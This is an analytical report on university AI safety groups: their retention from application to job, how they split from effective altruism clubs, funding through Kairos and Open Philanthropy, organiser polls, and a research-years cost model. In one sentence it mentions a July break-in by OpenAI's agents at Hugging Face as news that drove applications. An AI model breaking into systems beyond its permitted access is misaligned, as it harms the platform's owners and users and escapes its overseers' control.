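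A second programme, in which small groups worked through a demanding technical curriculum, did badly. By spring 2025, eight people had joined, and most planned to become full-time safety researchers. A year later, only two of about 40 participants still worked with AISI, and Khire and colleagues closed the programme. Some of the others may be doing safety research elsewhere, but the early plans did not reliably predict who would stay with AISI.

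### From application to job

The table compares the main introductory courses at each stage. Organisers defined the stages differently, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

| Group and period | Applied | Accepted or enrolled | Stayed | Became active | Took a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech EA club, spring 2022 | Not reported | 33 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported (about 15 planned to) |
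| Harvard and MIT, autumn 2022 | Over 230 | About 130 | About 60 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Wisconsin–Madison AI club, 2022–23 | 21 | Not reported | About 14 | 5 became organisers | None except organisers (about 4 had clear plans) |
| UBC, autumn 2024 | 58 | 32 | At least 16 | 1 wanted to facilitate | About 7, from the whole group |
| Georgia Tech AISI, 2024–25 | Over 160 | Roughly 100–130 | Not reported | Under 20% | Not reported |
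| Georgia Tech AISI, 2025–26 | 359 | About 169 | 50% technical, 85% policy | 50–100 in the whole group | Over 15 in the whole group, including fellowships |

No campus reported results for the same set of students at every stage. AISI's 15 placements include organisers and people who joined in earlier years, so dividing them by its 169 accepted applicants would not give a success rate. Many of the placements were also in temporary training programmes, which may not lead to a job.

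The early stages are clearer. At Harvard and MIT, about a quarter of applicants were still attending after one term. At Georgia Tech in 2024–25, most of those who enrolled never became engaged members. If that was also true in 2022, the 15 students with career plans probably included several who did nothing more about them. It is easy to state a plan at the end of a friendly course, particularly to an organiser who hopes to hear it, but to act on it a student has to build technical skills over several years, win a place in a competitive field, and often turn down a safer or better-paid job.

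### The limits of organisers' own reports

None of these accounts has a comparison group, so they can't show how many students would have entered AI safety anyway. AISI may be able to create one, since its organisers said that selection was noisy and that they missed several great applicants in autumn 2025 for lack of space. They could follow up the applicants they narrowly rejected and compare them with those they narrowly accepted. Choosing among similar applicants by lottery would give a better comparison.

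Organisers also have reasons to be optimistic about their own groups, since they want to recruit members and keep their funding. Most of these accounts openly describe dropouts and failed projects, which makes them more credible, but the organisers still decided which successes to credit to their groups.

Groups that fail are less likely to publish a retrospective. Failed attempts may leave only a comment, like Hazem's under *Help re start AI safety at UPenn*, which described trying and failing to find people to start EA groups at four nearby colleges. Most of the detailed accounts come from large or wealthy universities with strong computer science departments. *AI Safety University Organizing* states with high confidence that a programme's success depends heavily on the particular campus.

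No campus offered the same course to similar students through both an EA club and a separate group. Wisconsin–Madison came closest, but its clubs taught different subjects. Comparing earlier EA-run courses with later separate ones doesn't isolate the effect of separation either, because ChatGPT's release in between made AI a much more familiar subject. The UBC founders partly attributed interest in their group to the growing popularity of language models, and an EA club offering the same course in 2024 might have benefited just as much.

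## How the groups spread, and what counts, polls and surveys show

AI safety groups now exist at several times as many universities as in mid-2022. The growth is hard to put in one figure because people have counted different things.

### From 16 groups to about 70

In *AI safety university groups*, mic counted any club with significant AI safety activities, including EA clubs. Nine of the 16 had run AGI Safety Fundamentals that spring, and Columbia's EA club had written its own course. mic later added that there were about 30 such groups by November 2022. The 2024 guide to AI safety organising put the number at about 70. It didn't define an AI safety group, but it said many had left EA clubs, so it probably excluded EA clubs that merely ran an AI course. If so, the number by mic's definition was higher than 70.

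Kairos, a non-profit that began work in 2024, funds and mentors organisers of AI safety groups through its Pathfinder programme. In autumn 2025 Kairos had 65 organisers on the programme, at 51 universities in 11 countries. By 2026 it had more than 100 a semester, up from 15 in its early days. At the same ratio of organisers to universities, they would be at about 80 universities. The worldwide total is probably higher, because some groups presumably don't take part.

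The change is easier to see in the United States. mic's 2022 list included 11 American universities. By July 2026, 37 of the top 100 American universities had a group, according to the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which recruits students to found new ones. The later figure is more than three times as large, and it probably uses the stricter definition. The other 63 universities still had no group four years after mic called for more.

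### Virginia and NYU

Several campuses that mic listed under an EA name now have a separate group, including Georgia Tech, Harvard and Berkeley. The University of Virginia has VAISI, which uses both "Virginia AI Safety Initiative" and "Virginia AI Security Initiative" on its website. In August 2026 it was taking applications for two introductory courses, one on AI safety and one on AI policy. A student named Jason Chin founded it, so it may have little connection to the course that Virginia's EA club ran in 2022.

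New York University's EA club ran an AI safety course in 2022, but in 2026 NYU was one of 36 places where the Seeding Initiative most wanted to find a founder. An EA club there may still be running an AI course, which mic would have counted and the initiative apparently would not. Or the club may have died out, as student groups easily do when their leaders graduate. The 2024 guide lists finding successors as a significant challenge.

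Chin leads the Seeding Initiative with Thomas Rodskog, who founded a group at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They think a new group usually depends on a very unusual student, who knows about AI safety despite attending a university with no group, knows that programmes like Pathfinder exist, and is willing to start out alone as "the AI safety person" on campus. Chin and Rodskog look for candidates on LinkedIn, Reddit and Discord, and assess them in a short call. They then help those they select to find co-founders, build a website and apply to Pathfinder, and may do some of the early organising themselves. Chin wrote in a comment under *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* that the project had started with American universities because the team knew them best, and would probably expand.

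mic had thought a reading group was fairly simple to start. The teaching materials have only improved since then, and money and mentors are easier to find. If good universities still lack groups, the main shortage is probably of students willing to lead them.

### How the funding separated

In 2022 mic directed organisers to CEA for funding. In 2023 CEA tried mentoring AI safety organisers through a programme it had built for EA groups. That December Agustín Covarrubias, a CEA staff member, planned to move this work out of CEA. Covarrubias (2023) explained in *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support* that AI safety groups needed more technical training and different ways of communicating, while CEA's programme still had a public identity centred on EA. Covarrubias wanted a new name and brand, partly to reach organisers outside EA.

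The plan included a Fieldbuilder Support Program, and Kairos later ran a programme of that name, so Kairos is very probably the organisation that grew out of the plan. If so, the support for AI safety groups started inside an EA organisation and then left it, as many of the groups did.

Grants for EA and AI safety groups took longer to separate. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $405,254 for both kinds of group in London, according to its *Arcadia Impact* (2023). By mid-2025 it had handed responsibility for funding EA groups to CEA, and in July it closed its university programme and passed most AI safety groups to Kairos. Open Philanthropy said it still thought highly of student groups, but that organisers benefited from more active support than it could give.

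Pathfinder replaced Open Philanthropy's grants and kept funding at similar levels, according to *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025). Organisers without a legal entity now get a capped spending card instead of money in their own bank accounts. Kairos accepts only groups focused on AI safety or policy, and refers EA groups to CEA.

This rule gives organisers a reason to separate that is unrelated to students' preferences. An EA club that runs an AI course, as Georgia Tech's did in 2022, would have to apply to CEA for funding, while a separate group on the same campus could apply to Kairos. Some of the recent growth in separate groups may be due to this difference in funding.

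In 2026 Kairos announced $50 million over two years from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The money will pay for much more than student groups. Kairos also runs SPAR, a remote programme that pairs aspiring researchers with mentors, as well as workshops and a residency for people who want to do non-research work. It plans to start an incubator for new organisations, hire regional organisers for student groups, and found more groups at top universities. Some readers worried that it was taking on too many new projects at once. Its staff had already grown from three people in January to 12.

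Coefficient Giving also funds CEA, so the two kinds of student group still depend heavily on the same donor. Separate programmes let organisers specialise, but they don't make AI safety groups financially independent of effective altruism.

### Why the groups multiplied

The number of groups mic knew about nearly doubled between June and November 2022. mic's post came out at the start of this period and may have helped, though organisers at Stanford and Harvard had begun work on their groups before it appeared. mic may also simply have heard about more of the existing groups, having asked readers to report any that were missing. ChatGPT can't explain this early growth because it came out on the last day of November, and FTX collapsed too late in the period to explain much of it.

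Funding was also unusually plentiful. Open Philanthropy's grants for bringing people into work on global catastrophic risks tripled between 2021 and 2022. They fell in 2023 to about twice the 2021 level, but the number of groups kept rising, probably mainly because ChatGPT had by then made AI a familiar subject. At the end of 2023, Covarrubias described extreme growth in public interest in AI safety and a rapid fall in the stigma once attached to it.

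News about AI still brings people in. SPAR received 6,000 applications in one round in 2026, up from 2,400 six months earlier. According to Kairos, many applicants mentioned Claude Mythos, a model from Anthropic, or the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the extra applications were weak, but the number of strong ones also rose.

The FTX scandal probably affected what groups called themselves more than how many there were, since it gave students no new reason to care about AI.

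It is hard to find a clear effect of mic's post on later events. Covarrubias's plan for supporting the groups linked to Jeyapragasan's 2023 essay on the two kinds of organising, but not to mic's post. In August 2025, mic added a note to *AI safety university groups* directing new organisers to Kairos.

### What organisers thought in 2024

The 2024 guide came out of a small consultation. In June, 13 current and prospective organisers from nine universities met online. Organisers at seven universities then wrote accounts of their own groups, working separately so that they would not just adopt each other's views. In August, about 15 organisers voted on 21 claims at a workshop and discussed eight of them.

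Most of the voters wanted some distance from EA. 3.5 thought it was fine to hold social events or shared working sessions with the campus EA club, and 9 thought it was not. The half vote presumably came from someone who was torn. Voters were much keener on other clubs: they favoured trying to work with an AI ethics club by 8 to 0.5, and everyone favoured working with a general AI club. The questions differed somewhat, since a joint talk mixes two groups less than a regular social does.

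Even so, the guide marked as "uncertain" the claim that AI safety groups should actively distance themselves from EA groups. Some organisers feared that students interested in one would stay away because of the other, or that EA's reputation would hurt AI safety. Others thought that links with EA kept members motivated, especially where the same people ran both groups. One suggested compromise was to hold occasional joint events but no regular ones. These organisers would probably not have welcomed MacAskill's later suggestion that the two groups share many events.

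Organisers agreed far more about publicity: by 9 to 0.5, they thought that advertising should explicitly mention existential or catastrophic risks. In *AI safety university groups*, mic had suggested leaving out "existential risk" and "artificial general intelligence" when advertising a course, to appear more mainstream. By 2024 the subject was more mainstream, so organisers had less to lose by naming it. An honest description also helps attract people who want to work on the problem, which the founders at UBC found they had failed to do.

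The organisers voted 8 to 3.5 against the claim that outreach should be as truthful as possible, including being "doomy". This suggests that some of them would soften what they believed. A softer introduction can work. An organiser at the University of Buenos Aires reported that the group there at first said little about catastrophe. A physics professor who came to learn about bias in her research became a regular and found that the subject was much bigger than she had expected.

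Organisers voted 9 to 2 for accepting fewer than half of applicants to introductory courses. They also voted 9 to 3 against selecting for talent over motivation, which fits poorly with mic's advice to prioritise students likely to become exceptional.

These are the opinions of about 15 people in August 2024, most of them probably from groups doing well enough to send someone to a workshop. The guide describes them as rough early guesses. They show what experienced organisers preferred, but nobody tested whether groups that kept away from EA recruited better.

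### Whose groups the 2023 survey measured

The Seeding Initiative cites a 2023 Open Philanthropy survey in which people named university groups more often than any other influence on their careers. Asya Bergal, who works on Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team, published the main results in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (Bergal, 2026). The team asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Each person could name up to four influences, without a list to choose from. A quarter named a university group, compared with 20% for 80,000 Hours and 12% for EA conferences. Only 2% named the online version of AGI Safety Fundamentals.

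The category doesn't separate EA groups from AI safety groups. Most of the influences dated from 2020 to 2022, when there were few AI safety groups, and Bergal writes that many more people came to AI safety through EA before 2023. So most of the groups people named were probably EA groups.

The stories Bergal collected involve both EA groups and AI safety groups. Neel Nanda, who leads research at Google DeepMind, spent time with Cambridge's EA group as a student. A co-leader of MATS ranked the EA group at the University of Queensland as his most important influence. Two others, now at Redwood Research and OpenAI, gave much of the credit to the Harvard AI Safety Team. Bergal chose these people because they were doing work she thought valuable, so their stories can't show which kind of group does better on average.

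So the survey is good evidence that student groups can matter to people's careers, but a weak reason to prefer AI safety groups to EA groups. The team asked successful people what had helped them, but did not survey students who had attended the same groups and gone to work elsewhere. The answers may also be biased, because the team found some respondents through programmes it was funding, and respondents knew who was asking.

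### Eighty people in full-time jobs

Kairos has more recent evidence, which is a better measure than career plans. It identified around 80 people who took full-time AI safety jobs after going through one of its programmes. Staff had an AI agent use the records of past participants to search for their current jobs, then checked each result by hand and kept only people at organisations they considered committed to AI safety. Kairos calls the figure conservative.

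The figure covers all of Kairos's programmes, not just student groups. SPAR alone expected to accept more than 500 people in its 2026 round. Kairos believes it was largely responsible for many of the 80 careers because it reaches people early, because many of them had used no other programme, and because it surveys participants before and after. These reasons are sound, but someone keen enough to apply to a research programme might well have found another way into such a career.

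The count also leaves out anyone who went to work on capabilities instead. One reader of the announcement worried that better safety research could help companies move faster, and wanted Kairos to encourage people to leave jobs where they were making things worse. An organiser replied that Kairos screened applicants for their concern about AI risk and also supported policy work.

The organiser who wrote the short-timelines advice for student groups in early 2025 observed that the most impactful careers to come out of the groups had often been the organisers' own. If that is right, a new group could be worthwhile even on a campus where it recruits few others.

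### What a student group might be worth

The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* tried in July 2023 to estimate how much research such groups produce for their money. The centre, a non-profit, measured benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of full-time work by an average research scientist at peak productivity, done now, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resistant to inputs designed to fool them. For each participant, the modellers calculated:

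research years = role × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (hours × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

"Role" weights people by the job they are likely to get. A scientist counts as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or doctoral student as 0.1. A programme's benefit is the total with it minus the total without it.

In the modellers' simplest example, a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a scientist and spending 58 years on relevant research that they would not otherwise have done. That gives 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 expected research years per student, or 11.6 for all ten, which is 58 research years per million dollars.

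The modellers considered a hypothetical well-funded student group at a top university, similar to those at Harvard, MIT and Stanford. They estimated that it would spend $350,000 and produce about 50 research years, or 140 per million dollars. The comparable figures were 340 for undergraduate research stipends, 170 for paying an unusually able scientist to switch to safety research for a year, and 19 for the centre's own discontinued summer course.

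The modellers said openly that many of their inputs were quick guesses. They treated research done a year later as worth 20% less. With a much higher discount, the student group came first among the four student programmes they compared, and with a very low one it came joint last. Reasonable disagreements about which research topics matter could change the results by a factor of 1,000. The model also counts only technical research, so graduates who go into AI policy add nothing to its estimates.

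The model doesn't include an EA group, so it can't show whether an AI safety group is a better use of money than one. It is mainly useful for identifying which assumptions matter most. Covarrubias drew on it to argue for specialised support, but suspected that it missed members' influence on people outside the group.

### How soon students can contribute

The student group did well when later research was heavily discounted because it included doctoral students, who would start producing research sooner. The short-timelines advice to favour graduate students and skilled researchers rests on similar reasoning. Its writer expected human safety researchers to become largely obsolete once AI could do almost all remote work, and cited the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave even odds that AI would reach that point by the end of 2027.

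One reader replied that people with little experience had often done some of the best safety research, so undergraduates might be the better choice even with only two years to go. Organisers in the 2024 guide were very confident that graduate students were hard to attract, especially for groups that had none already.

Kairos once had the same worry about time. It estimated that the best people in its programmes would need one to three years to start having an impact, and considered shifting much of its effort elsewhere. By 2026 it had cut the estimate to five to nine months and was expanding its work with student groups. It thinks the time has shortened mainly because people feel more urgency. Some have dropped out of university or left well-paid jobs to work on AI safety. Bergal has also seen some university students do useful work within a year.

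The shorter estimate applies only to the most promising participants, roughly the top 10% in SPAR and the top 30% in Pathfinder. Pathfinder's participants are organisers, who usually know far more than the members of their introductory courses. An organiser at the University of Chicago thought a first-year student with no research experience would still need three years or more to reach a good research organisation, even though a student group could save them about a year.

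The two estimates are compatible because they describe different students. If Kairos is right, organisers who expect advanced AI soon have less reason to prefer a graduate student to a skilled undergraduate. They still have reason to doubt that a beginner will be ready in time, and most people who sign up for an introductory course are beginners.
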